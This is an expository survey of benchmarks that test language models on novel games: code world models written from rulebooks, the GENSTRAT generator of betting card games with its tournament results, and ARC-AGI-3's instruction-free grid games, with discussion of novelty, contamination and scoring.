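GameSmith's test for duplicates comes closer to a novelty check because it compares how games play. If two games have similar statistics under random play, a program tries the same moves in both and rejects the newer game if the results always match. Three games failed this test. But the program compares a new game only with those already in the collection. That may be why it admitted Crosslink, where one side connects north to south and the other west to east, as in Hex. Adding Hex, Kayles and other published games to the collection would let the program catch exact copies whose moves match those of the originals. It could catch the race to 15 only if somebody first worked out which number corresponds to which square.

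## Invented board and card games that models must turn into code

In gg-bench, a model wrote both the rulebook and the program that ran the game. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a model a game's rulebook and asked it only for the program, which they call a code world model. A search algorithm then used the program to choose moves. Researchers can therefore check whether the model understood the rules by comparing the program with the real game, and separately use match results to judge how good the moves were.

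### From rulebook to program

Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a game's rules in English and records of five games between players who move at random, then writes Python functions. One function lists the legal moves in a position and another returns the position after a move. Others give the player whose turn it is, what each player can see, and the payoffs.

The harness turns every recorded move into tests for the program. In one of the games, a kind of chess, the general can move two squares sideways. If the program treats the general as an ordinary king, it will leave the move from C3 to C5 off its list of legal moves, and a test based on that position will fail. The harness sends the error to Gemini, which revises the code. This continues until the program passes every test or the harness has called Gemini 500 times.

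Before each move, a search algorithm uses the program to simulate 1,000 continuations and picks a move that tends to turn out well. In a card game, the algorithm also has to guess the hidden cards, so Gemini writes another function that proposes deals consistent with what the player has seen.

### Four games made for the test

Lehrach and colleagues used six known games and four they invented. They count a game as new if no source code for it exists on the internet, which is a fairly weak standard. Their generalized tic-tac-toe, which requires four in a row on a 6×6 board, closely resembles games that people have written about for decades. Hand of War takes the children's card game War and adds a hand of three cards to choose from. In Quadranto, two players hunt each other on a 4×4 grid, and each knows only which quarter of the grid the other is in.

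The fourth game, generalized chess, has the most unusual rules. Infantry, cavalry and a general fight on a 5×5 board, and capturing the enemy general wins. A cavalry piece always moves three squares in total, either forward, to one particular side, or some of each, and it never goes back. The opposite corner is eight squares away counted this way, so a cavalry piece can move at most twice in a game. This limit isn't in the rulebook, and a program can implement every cavalry move correctly without encoding it, but a player who notices it will be careful about when to use those two moves.

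### Results on known and new games

The table shows how many calls to Gemini each program took on average and how often the program was right about 10,000 moves from other games. It also shows how the program with search did in 200 games against Gemini choosing its moves directly. Gemini had no list of legal moves and forfeited a game if it failed to give a valid move.

| Game | New? | Calls | Accuracy (%) | Wins–losses–draws for search | Wins by forfeit |
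|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 2 | 100 | 5–0–195 | 0 |
| Connect Four | No | 2 | 100 | 200–0–0 | 3 |
| Backgammon | No | 17 | 99.9 | 200–0–0 | 200 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | Yes | 2 | 100 | 182–17–1 | 0 |
| Generalized chess | Yes | 5 | 100 | 200–0–0 | 189 |
| Quadranto | Yes | 6 | 100 | 166–26–8 | 16 |
| Hand of War | Yes | 144 | 98 | 68–118–14 | 16 |

Complicated procedures seem to have caused Gemini more trouble than unfamiliar rules. The new chess took fewer calls than backgammon. The worst program was for gin rummy, a well-known game with an intricate scoring phase. Gemini used all 500 calls on it, and the program still got only about 75% of the moves right.

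Search beat Gemini's direct play 200–0 in generalized chess, but 189 of the wins were forfeits, so the score is weak evidence that search chooses better moves. Gemini wrote a program that listed the legal moves without error, yet it rarely finished a game without making an invalid move. Stating a rule correctly in code and applying it on every turn are evidently different abilities, and the program's accuracy measures only the first. Some forfeits may also have come from the required move format, which is a likely factor in backgammon, where Gemini forfeited every game.

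Gemini also lost when its moves were legal. Lehrach and colleagues trained small neural networks inside the programs against only a random player. Gemini moved first in 100 games of the new chess against one of these networks, forfeiting 5 and losing another 90 while playing legal moves. These results don't show that novelty caused the losses, since Gemini also lost all 200 games of Connect Four.

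Models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro break fewer rules, but search still has a large advantage over choosing moves directly. In Rada and Lisý's experiments, three models won every Connect Four game against a random player, so they could follow the rules, but they lost every game to a search program. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4-mini play Connect Four both directly and through its own program with search. The program won 29–1, even though the direct player made no illegal moves.

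Hand of War is the exception in the table. The program lost 118 games, 50 of them by forfeit. When Lehrach and colleagues removed the hidden cards from the recorded games, the new programs did better, winning 95 games and losing 67. The researchers suspect that Gemini could write a simpler program because it had less to reproduce.

Lehrach and colleagues also matched each program against the same kind of search running on the real rules. In generalized chess the program won 67 games and lost 60, but in backgammon it lost 185 of 200. They nevertheless describe the two as similarly good in all the games. The backgammon program was 99.9% accurate, but a few errors at decisive moments could explain its losses.

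### Checking that a model doesn't know the pieces

Aguilar Martín's experiments with the 5×5 chess game required a model to work from the rulebook, so the first step was to check that GPT-5.4 hadn't already learned the game. Lehrach and colleagues published it on October 6, 2025, about five weeks after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. Aguilar Martín also asked the model for the board size, the number of pieces, their moves, the winning condition and the starting position, and allowed it to decline. It answered "I do not know" to all five questions. As a control, the model was also asked in the same session about Kuhn poker, a tiny game from the research literature, which it described completely and correctly. This makes it less likely that the five refusals were only caution.

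In a further check, the model had to write a program from game records alone, without the rules. All five attempts at the 5×5 game failed, but two of five attempts at generalized tic-tac-toe succeeded. Aguilar Martín attributes those two successes to recall, though the model could also have worked out the rules from the records.

The published board game Trike shows why a model's own account of what it knows isn't enough to show that a game is new to it. The model said that it did not reliably know Trike's rules, but when asked to program the game without being given them, it confidently wrote wrong ones. A model may be influenced by material that it partly remembers but does not recite. Aguilar Martín therefore claims only that there was no detectable recall of the 5×5 game. Even that may not hold for newer models, because the 2025 paper prints the complete rules of all four invented games.

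### A rule that random play seldom reaches

Aguilar Martín then added a tiebreak to the 5×5 game. If both generals are still alive after the players have made 100 moves in total, the side with more pieces wins. GPT-5.4-mini received the rules without the tiebreak, and its programs were tested on about 40 random games that used the tiebreak.

Random players leave their generals exposed, so most of their games end early. Skilled players, here meaning search programs, protect their generals and often reach move 100. The tiebreak decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of skilled ones. If a rule decides a share $r$ of random games, the chance that it decides none of $N$ recorded games is

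$$(1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.025$, the chance of never seeing the tiebreak is about 36% in 40 games and 88% in five games, the number Lehrach and colleagues recorded. An evaluator would need about 117 random games to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Nine of 20 programs passed every test, in each case because the tiebreak had not decided any of the recorded games. Search players using these nine programs scored 34.5% against a search player using the true rules. A draw counted as half a win, so an even match would give about 50%. When the model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed, and they scored 47.1%.

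The nine programs may have had other faults too, so Aguilar Martín also tested a handwritten program that lacked only the tiebreak. Over 2,400 games it scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for a player with the full rules. Leaving out one rule lowered the score by 9.1 percentage points, even though the program was right about more than 98% of the positions that the search considered. The positions where the tiebreak matters decide games, but they are too rare for the error to lower average accuracy much.

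This shows that such a failure can happen, not that it is common. Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak to demonstrate the failure, and tried five added rules in Connect Four without finding one that was both rare in random play and important in skilled play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* also concerns rules missing from the rulebook, whereas Lehrach and colleagues supplied complete rules. Lehrach and colleagues also measured accuracy partly on games with skilled players, so they were less likely to miss a gap of this kind. However, they used only random play in the tests for accepting a program. A follow-up, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), finds the same kind of failure in settings where positions vary continuously.

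The remedy is to include skilled play in the tests. In Beacon, another game that Aguilar Martín invented, play reaches the final round only if both players make eight safe moves each, which random players manage about once in 65,000 games. A program with an error in that round passed a test of 2,000 random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a skilled game exposed the error. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that also checks a program while it is in use, stopping a plan as soon as the real game differs from the program's prediction.

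### Translating rules and inferring them

In Aguilar Martín's experiments, no model added the tiebreak, even after seeing games that ended that way. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote 120 programs from the incomplete rules and up to 200 recorded games, with fresh games at each revision, and every program lacked the tiebreak. The error messages in those runs did not show the correct result, so Aguilar Martín fixed the messages and tried again. All 12 new programs still lacked the rule, although nine got almost everything else right.

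Adaptation includes revising one's play in response to feedback, and these models did not even revise their account of the rules. They translated the rulebook into code but did not infer what was missing from it. However, the prompt supplied rules to implement and the records contradicted them, so a model might reasonably have followed the rulebook over the records. In one trial, Claude Sonnet noticed the mismatch but concluded that its program "already matched the specification". A fairer test of inference would warn the model that the rulebook may be incomplete. Stronger models may also do better.

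### Training a small model to write the programs

Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, asked whether a small model could learn to write such programs in one attempt. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 23 games, first on finished programs and then with rewards for passing automatic checks. They tested it on seven other games, including the four from Lehrach and colleagues and a new one, Converge, which Serapio and colleagues created with Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was released before any of these five games.

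Training raised the average score over all checks from 47.3% to 53.2%, but many of those checks only test whether the code runs properly. On the checks of whether a program follows the game's rules, the score rose from 8.5% to 14.4%, compared with 33.8% for GPT-4o. The score rose from 1.6% to 20.8% in generalized chess but stayed at zero in Converge.

Familiarity with a game again helped little. GPT-4o passed 52% of the rule checks for Converge but only 19% for Y, a published connection game, and none for gin rummy. The checks rely on sample games that a language model wrote, and some of those may be wrong. Serapio and colleagues did not have the programs play matches, so a program with a high score could still have a rare error that loses games.

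### Programming or strategy

A critic could object that attaching search turns a test of strategy into a test of programming. Once the program is correct, the search algorithm chooses every move, and it works the same way whether the game is famous or new. The 200–0 result in generalized chess would then not show whether Gemini could work out how to use cavalry that move at most twice.

The critic is right about the match results. In generalized chess, the same search played about as well with Gemini's program as with the real rules, so the strength came from the search. Gemini could contribute some strategy by writing a function that estimates who is ahead in an unfinished game. Lehrach and colleagues tried this, but it improved play in only two of the ten games, generalized tic-tac-toe and a bargaining game.

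A model can also write code that chooses the moves. *AutoHarness* (2026) tests such code on well-known games and puzzles. The code scored 1.000 in a peg-jumping puzzle, against 0.429 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, but only 0.459 in a game of choosing between uncertain payoffs, where GPT-5.2 scored 1.000. Strategy code written for an unfamiliar game would be better evidence of adaptation, provided the evaluator checks whether the code simply contains its own search.

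The objection does not affect program accuracy, which is a useful measure because it excludes strategy. If a model writes an exact program for a new game and then plays the game badly, it probably didn't misread the rulebook. It may still have trouble applying the rules during play, as Gemini's 189 forfeits suggest. An evaluator could remove that difficulty by using the model's own program to give it a list of legal moves each turn.

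## GENSTRAT, a generator of new betting games

Shadarevian and colleagues built GENSTRAT to produce two-player card games by combining parts at random, so no language model writes the rules. On every turn the harness gives the player a list of legal moves. The benchmark dates from May 2026, and the researchers added three newer models in September.

### Games assembled from phases

A GENSTRAT game has a deck, private hands, chips and a series of phases. Players may bet, bid in an auction, make secret choices at the same time, or look at some of the hidden cards. Conditions, such as whether one player has more chips than the other, decide which phases take place and who gets a special role. At the end, the players compare hands under a scoring rule that varies from game to game. The generator samples the order of the phases and details such as hand sizes. It writes an English rulebook from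 the same structure that runs the game.

A seed number determines all these choices only if the generator settings stay the same. In a side experiment on reasoning effort, a cache supplied the default version of the game instead of the benchmark version for nine seeds, and Shadarevian and colleagues had to exclude the affected matches. An evaluator who wants to rebuild a game should therefore store its settings along with the seed.

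Many random combinations play badly, so two players who move at random first try each game 2,000 times. GENSTRAT rejects the game if:

- the players make more than ten moves each on average
- one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner
- more than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals
- more than 40% of the conditions hold less than 15% or more than 85% of the time
- the rulebook contains a branch that play can never reach

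Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. Unlike GAVEL and gg-bench, GENSTRAT doesn't check whether a stronger player beats a weaker one, and some of its games turned out to need little skill. In the easiest third of the benchmark, eleven of the twelve models scored within about half a chip per deal of each other.

To pick 50 varied games from the 2,000, the researchers gave each game six rough complexity scores and treated the scores as coordinates. They started with the most central game and kept adding the one farthest from those already chosen. This favours unusual games, so the 50 are not a typical sample of what the generator produces.

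### The game from seed 4643

Alice and Bob each start with ten chips and put three into the pot. The deck has eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and of hearts. Each player gets three cards, which leaves two. Some hands let a player look at one of the opponent's cards, chosen at random. Alice gets this look only if her cards are all of one suit, while Bob gets it with at least two clubs or with three hearts. Of the 56 possible hands, 8 qualify for Alice and 32 for Bob, so Alice starts with a look 14% of the time and Bob 57%.

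In the first betting round, a player can bet any number of chips. Before the second round, each player can take another peek, which costs a chip half the time, and then draws a card. The player with more chips secretly becomes the Sage and gets a further peek; a coin flip breaks ties. After the betting, players may get to swap cards or choose secretly between Press, Hold and Bluff, a choice that moves chips and cards around.

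If nobody folds, the higher hand wins the pot. Jacks count 11, queens 12 and kings 13, but each king subtracts 3 points and a pair of jacks adds 3. A king is therefore worth no more than a ten, and two jacks beat two queens by 25 to 24. Anyone who valued these cards as in ordinary poker would misjudge these hands.

Other consequences take longer to find. The betting ends once a player has three chips or fewer. Both players have seven after paying into the pot, so a called bet of four or more cancels the second round, along with its peeks and extra card. Players enter any second round with equal chips, so they tie for the role of Sage unless one of them has just paid for a peek. If only Alice takes that peek, she falls behind half the time, and her chance of becoming the Sage drops from 50% to 25%. The rulebook doesn't state these consequences, so a model has to work them out.

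### Five measures of complexity

After choosing the games, Shadarevian and colleagues replaced the six rough scores with five better measures, which they computed from play between simple programs:

- *State space* is the number of different situations that players encounter in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale.
- *Information* is how much a search program loses if it ignores its own cards.
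- *Precision* is how much a player loses by choosing an action next to the best one, such as betting three chips when four is best.
- *Opponent dependence* is how much the gap in value between actions changes with the opponent's strategy.
- *Temporal contingency* is how much the comparison between actions depends on what the player can't yet know, which includes the unseen cards, the opponent's strategy and the player's own later moves.

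To measure temporal contingency, a program takes a decision from a simulated game and tries every legal action in the same 360 possible futures. It then splits the variance of the results into three parts:

$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{action}} + V_{\text{future}} + V_{\text{interaction}}$$

$V_{\text{action}}$ reflects that some actions are better on average, and $V_{\text{future}}$ that some futures are luckier whatever the player does. $V_{\text{interaction}}$ reflects that different actions suit different futures. Temporal contingency is the interaction's share of the total, averaged over many decisions. Here is an invented decision with two equally likely futures, with results in chips:

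| | Good future | Bad future |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | +6 | −6 |
| Check | +2 | −2 |

Both actions average 0, so $V_{\text{action}}$ is 0. The two futures average +4 and −4, so $V_{\text{future}}$ is 16. Each result is 2 chips away from the average of its future, so $V_{\text{interaction}}$ is 4 and its share of the total is 4/20, or 20%. If betting were 2 chips better than checking in both futures, the share would be zero, and the player could bet without thinking about what might come next.

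A game can score high without rewarding planning. The researchers point out that guessing one hidden coin flip gets the maximum score of 1, although there is nothing to plan. The game from seed 4643 ranks at the 88th percentile of the benchmark on this measure. Its bets do have later consequences, but part of its score may come from the unseen cards.

### The tournament

Twelve models played 40,412 matches, each a single deal. Every deal occurred twice with the same cards and the seats swapped, so if Bob's seat had an advantage, as it may in seed 4643, both models got it once. The strength $\alpha$ of each model comes from fitting

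$$y = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon$$

to all the matches. Here $y$ is Alice's chips minus Bob's at the end, $i$ and $j$ are the models in those seats, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, mainly the luck of the cards. The strengths sum to zero. If one model's strength is 1 higher than another's, it should finish a deal one chip ahead on average. For comparison, if Alice opens with a bet in seed 4643 and Bob folds, she finishes six chips ahead. The models played each other and not trained agents as in gg-bench, so the strengths are relative.

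| Model | All 50 games | Eight hardest games (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 | +1.52 (0.95 to 2.09) |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +1.22 (0.88 to 1.57) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 | +0.74 (−0.23 to 1.55) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +1.28 (0.96 to 1.59) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.72 (0.28 to 1.20) |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 | +1.10 (0.58 to 1.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about +0.15 | +0.11 (−0.23 to 0.45) |
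| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.26 (−0.61 to 0.07) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.10 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −1.07 (−1.41 to −0.74) |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −1.22 (−1.62 to −0.83) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −4.05 (−4.46 to −3.61) |

\* Added in September 2026.

The order of the top four is uncertain. In a fit without Llama, the interval for GPT-5.4 (0.32 to 0.50) lies entirely within the interval for GPT-6 Astra (0.30 to 0.70). The September models also met only one to three opponents per game. Gemini 3.8 Flash played 500 pairs of deals against three opponents, while Gemini 3.1 Pro played more than 5,000. The ranking also depends on counting chips, which the prompt told the models to maximize. A ranking by number of wins favours models that win often but by little, and its rank correlation with the ranking by chips is only 0.77.

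The gap between the best and worst models is 3.3 chips across all 50 games and 5.6 chips on the eight hardest. This comparison is partly circular, because Shadarevian and colleagues defined hardness by weighting the five measures by how strongly they separated these same models. The gap was still 5.2 chips when they learned the weights on half of the games and applied them to the other half. Sorting the games by temporal contingency alone, which uses no model results, gives gaps of 1.8, 3.0 and 5.0 chips for the lowest, middle and highest thirds.

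Higher stakes explain part of the growth in the gap between models on harder games. In chips, the gap on the hardest games is 1.69 times the gap on all 50 games. After dividing by how much results vary in each game under random play, the ratio is 1.35. The strictest correction, dividing by the variation in the tournament itself, gives 1.12, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.25. So the hard games separate the models better, but perhaps by much less than the chip totals suggest.

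The models' written reasoning fits this pattern. Gemini 3 Flash rated the reasoning behind 9,778 moves from 0 to 3 on how far ahead it planned. An extra point was associated with 0.93 more chips in games with high temporal contingency than in other games. This correlation may not be causal, because some positions give players both more reason to plan and more chips to win.

### Errors in the rulebooks

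Automatic generation also produced errors. An audit found that 34 of the 50 rulebooks omitted or misstated a detail. Some, for example, didn't mention that a forced discard takes the oldest card in the hand, and twelve were wrong about when players pay for hidden actions. Both players read the same text and played both seats, so the errors didn't favour either seat, but they could still disadvantage a model that relied more on the text. The effect appears small, since no rating changed by more than 0.28 chips when Shadarevian and colleagues excluded the games with each kind of error in turn.

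The researchers also found a bug in the game engine that affected about 1% of matches. They replayed in full the two games with that bug and the two where the wording seemed most likely to matter, and no model's strength changed by more than 0.13 chips.

To catch such errors, the researchers now ask a model from another family to write a program for each game from its rulebook alone. They then compare that program with the engine, much as GameSmith compares two programs. When they planted rule changes that affect play, this check caught them in 66 of 68 cases. It also raised 82 flags on the benchmark games, most of them caused by errors in the new programs, so a person still has to review the flags.

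### Fresh games and other kinds of game

To test whether the results carry over to new games, Shadarevian and colleagues drew ten more from the generator and predicted each model's strength on them before any match. Over 440 matches, the rank correlation between predicted and observed strength was 0.96, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.99. Of the ten models that played, only Claude Fable 5.1 moved by more than one place, from fifth to third.

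A high correlation doesn't rule out contamination, because large differences in ability would keep the order much the same even if a few models had memorized some games. The September models allow a more specific check, because they might have trained on the games published in May. A model that had memorized those games should have done worse relative to GPT-5.4 on the fresh ones. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.4 by 0.08 chips on the 50 games and 0.09 on the fresh ones, while Claude Fable 5.1 trailed it by 0.19 chips on the 50 games and only 0.04 on the fresh ones. These differences are noisy with so few matches, but they show no sign that either model memorized the benchmark.

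The ranking of models also held in games less like the original ones. In ten generated card games without betting, its rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.83. The researchers also built six games without the betting-game generator: three card games, a board game on hexagons with hidden areas, a repeated market, and a contract negotiation. Correlations with the benchmark ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for single games and reached 0.95 for the average over all six. Individual models' ranks still varied between games. Claude Fable 5.1 was first in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the three card games.

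Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether the benchmark only measures general model quality by comparing it with LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers. LMArena had a rank correlation of 0.72 with strength on the six games, well below the benchmark's 0.95. The benchmark still predicted results on the six games after the researchers controlled for LMArena scores, with a partial correlation of 0.90, though with ten models the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. The benchmark thus seems to measure something more specific. But people vote for chatbot answers partly on style, so a test of mathematical reasoning would have been a more demanding comparison.

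### Poker knowledge and transfer

The models were certainly trained on text about poker, so they might do well by treating every betting game as a version of it. Shadarevian and colleagues measured how far each game is from Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting, and from Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds. If the stronger models' lead came from familiarity with these games, it should shrink with distance. Instead, it grew by about 0.3 chips per standard deviation of distance, but the more distant games also tend to be more complex. Once the researchers controlled for the five complexity measures, distance had no detectable effect on the lead, with every estimate within 0.1 chips of zero.

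This is good evidence that the models didn't win by recognizing Kuhn or Leduc poker. But much poker strategy applies to any game with bets and hidden cards, such as betting strong hands, bluffing with some weak ones, and comparing the cost of a call with the size of the pot. A model could use this knowledge throughout the benchmark, so comparing near and distant games would not reveal it.

The researchers accept this because they set out to measure transfer. They want to predict how a model will behave in the markets and auctions where companies might deploy it, which no benchmark can reproduce exactly. A model that brings useful strategy from poker to an auction should score well on such a test. But an evaluator who wants to isolate adaptation cannot tell from a high GENSTRAT score whether the model adapted to the new game or reused strategy it already knew.

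It would become more so if a developer trained a model on the generator's games, as DeepMind trained AdA on games from XLand. Comparing the model's results on newly generated games with its results on the six games from outside the generator would help detect such training.

### Play against an exact equilibrium

Many of the games are small enough to solve, so a model's result need not depend on the other models. Shadarevian and colleagues computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games, and ten models played against these strategies from both seats. The strongest models broke even, the three weakest lost almost a chip per deal, and none came out ahead.

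A player can break even against an equilibrium opponent and still be easy to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, which is the equilibrium strategy, but would lose every round to anyone who noticed. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) calls this a frequency mistake, because the player uses a reasonable action too often. Matches against an equilibrium player reveal only value mistakes, which are actions that lose even against such a player.

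On 24 of the solved games, Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated the regret of 66,306 individual decisions from the tournament. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with zero regret 99% of the time and was nearly as accurate on the hardest third of these games, where most of the other top models fell to between 87% and 95%. Because the games were generated, memorized solutions are unlikely to explain such accuracy, although general poker knowledge surely helped.

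The models did make frequency mistakes. In situations where the equilibrium strategy randomizes, the researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times. No model mixed its actions as the equilibrium strategy does, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9% of these situations. In these games, an opponent who knew GPT-6 Astra's habits could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal from them, compared with 0.13 for the weakest models.

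Models have the same problem in one of the simplest known games, so unfamiliar rules are not the cause. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice. If that player's prize for one of the two matches is raised, their own equilibrium strategy should stay at 50–50, because the other player would exploit any lean towards the bigger prize. When one match paid eight times the base prize, all six models, reasoning step by step, chose the action with the bigger prize at least 95% of the time. Human players did so 96% of the time in an earlier experiment. Even when told the exact probabilities to use, no model reliably followed them without a random-number tool.

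Near-perfect play in small games also doesn't extend to large ones. Provost and colleagues, who work for a company that sells poker training, had language models each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against the company's near-equilibrium program. Every model lost, and the best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both among the top models on GENSTRAT, lost about 18 and 31, while a player who always folds lost 65. Hold'em is the most widely discussed form of poker, so the models' losses probably have more to do with the game's size than its novelty.

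Small models can fail even at small, well-known games. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five published games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. They looked at 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which good play depends on the situation. In 10 of them, the model chose the same action every time.

### Playing against a known strategy

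An equilibrium player is hard to beat but doesn't take advantage of a weak opponent. In the three-card game from seed 4968, GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that an equilibrium player sometimes bluffs with a jack. But Llama 3.3 70B called every bet, so each bluff lost six chips, and GPT-6 Astra finished with a strength of −0.95 in that game despite ranking first overall.

Shadarevian and colleagues therefore tested whether models could exploit an opponent's strategy if they knew it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 wrote the programs that served as opponents. In some matches the prompt included the opponent's program and a description in English, and in others only the usual rules. The three models that played both ways gained an average of 0.72 chips per deal from seeing the strategy, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.30. GPT-5.4 gained 0.87. Llama's gain of 0.45 could be due to chance, because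 its interval extends well below zero.

On five solved games, the researchers scored each model's replies from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best. When the models could see the strategy, four of the five scored between 0.97 and 1.02, about as well as possible (sampling error can push a score above 1). When they couldn't, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.7 and 0.8. Llama scored 0.53 in both cases.

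This is the clearest evidence of adaptation in GENSTRAT. The opponent's program was new, so no text could have contained the best reply to it, and the models changed their play to suit the program they had just read. But they didn't have to discover the strategy themselves. Each match is a single deal, and the models keep no memory of earlier ones, so they had almost no chance to learn a hidden program's strategy. A series of deals against the same hidden program, with the earlier deals kept in the prompt, would test whether a model can work out an opponent's strategy from play.

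## ARC-AGI-3, hand-made games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no rules, unlike GENSTRAT, where both players read the rules before the first bet. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few controls, and must find out by playing what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released the 135 games in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%. By September, one model had scored 99.9%. Models may have become much better at working out unfamiliar games, or they may now be familiar with this kind of game.

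### A grid and a few buttons

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. The screen is a 64×64 grid, and each cell has one of 16 colours. Each game uses some of seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so a player isn't penalised for thinking slowly. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not how to win.

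In the public game cd82, for example, one button turns a container, another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a picture in the top left corner, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Nobody tells the player that the picture is a target.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is a wordless tutorial, and random play sometimes beats it. In the game ls20, for instance, a random player beats the first level once in 355 tries. The designers allowed random play to beat later levels at most once in 10,000 tries.

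Human designers made every game by hand, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ten members of the public then tried each candidate, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game passed this test. However, only 145 of the 342 attempts at the public games listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

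### Rules meant to keep the games new

The designers could use only ideas that people have without schooling: that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They ruled out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures of things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". These bans remove surface clues like those that meaningful names gave models in the general game playing experiments.

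Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. The designers considered two of their own games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the combined length of two separate solution programs.

This test is more lenient than it sounds. If each game takes a 200-line program to solve, the pair fails only if a single program of 200 lines or fewer solves both. If the solutions share 150 lines and each needs 50 of its own, the joint program has 250 lines, and both games stay in the set. When the separate programs are already as short as possible, a joint program must be at least as long as the one for the harder game, so it can never be shorter than half their combined length. It can equal half only when the same program works for both games unchanged. Even tic-tac-toe and the race to 15 might pass as different games,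 because a joint program would need one solver plus a small table matching numbers to squares. In practice nobody writes the shortest possible program, so the outcome also depends on the programmer.

Still, the test rightly compares how games are solved rather than how they look or are described. GAVEL's grid and the code comparison in gg-bench don't compare how games are solved. But the designers ran the test only on pairs of their own games, and relied on their own judgement to assess similarity to published games.

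### What Gemini 3 knew about colours

ARC Prize had used secret test sets before. In its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The files store each colour as a digit, for example 3 for green and 6 for magenta.

When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on these puzzles, the prompt contained the digits but not the benchmark's name or the colour each digit stands for. The model's reasoning still included the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Nothing in a grid of digits implies that 3 is green, so the model must have learned the colour code in training. ARC Prize concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model. The model could have learned the code from the public puzzles, which have been online for years, so this doesn't show that it had seen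 any of the secret ones.

Keeping test puzzles secret is not enough to make them new to a model. A developer can have a model write and solve thousands of ARC-like puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. After training on millions of such puzzles, a model needs little adaptation to solve a secret one of the same kind. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with the first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. An evaluator who withholds the seeds of a public generator has the same problem.

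*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means preparing a system with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on those games. To demonstrate how easy this is, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human solutions. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training it on similar games or by building strategies for such games into its harness. Such a system may never have encountered anything close to a particular secret game, but it would still be prepared for the genre's conventions, such as introducing the controls in the first level and building on that level in later ones.

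### Three sets of games

Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize uses them to test models that run on their developers' servers. The remaining 55 are fully private and used only in a yearly competition. The public games are just a demonstration, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, which gave anyone plenty of examples to train on.

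The private games also use a wider range of mechanics than the public games, with limited overlap between the two sets, and combine them in more complicated ways. XLand's main test lacked this kind of separation. A developer who trains on lookalikes of the 25 public games should gain less on the private ones, though both sets share the same controls, grid and level structure.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of whether the public or semi-private games are harder. It described the public games as easier for both people and models in its April 2026 technical report. In its current testing policy, it describes the public set as harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. Contrary to that expectation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in July.

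### Scoring by number of actions

A preview competition in summer 2025 showed what a system can achieve by trial and error. The winner scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions change the picture and then tried a great many of them. ARC Prize therefore scores each completed level by the number of actions it took. If the human baseline is $h$ actions and the model needs $a$, the level score is

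$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

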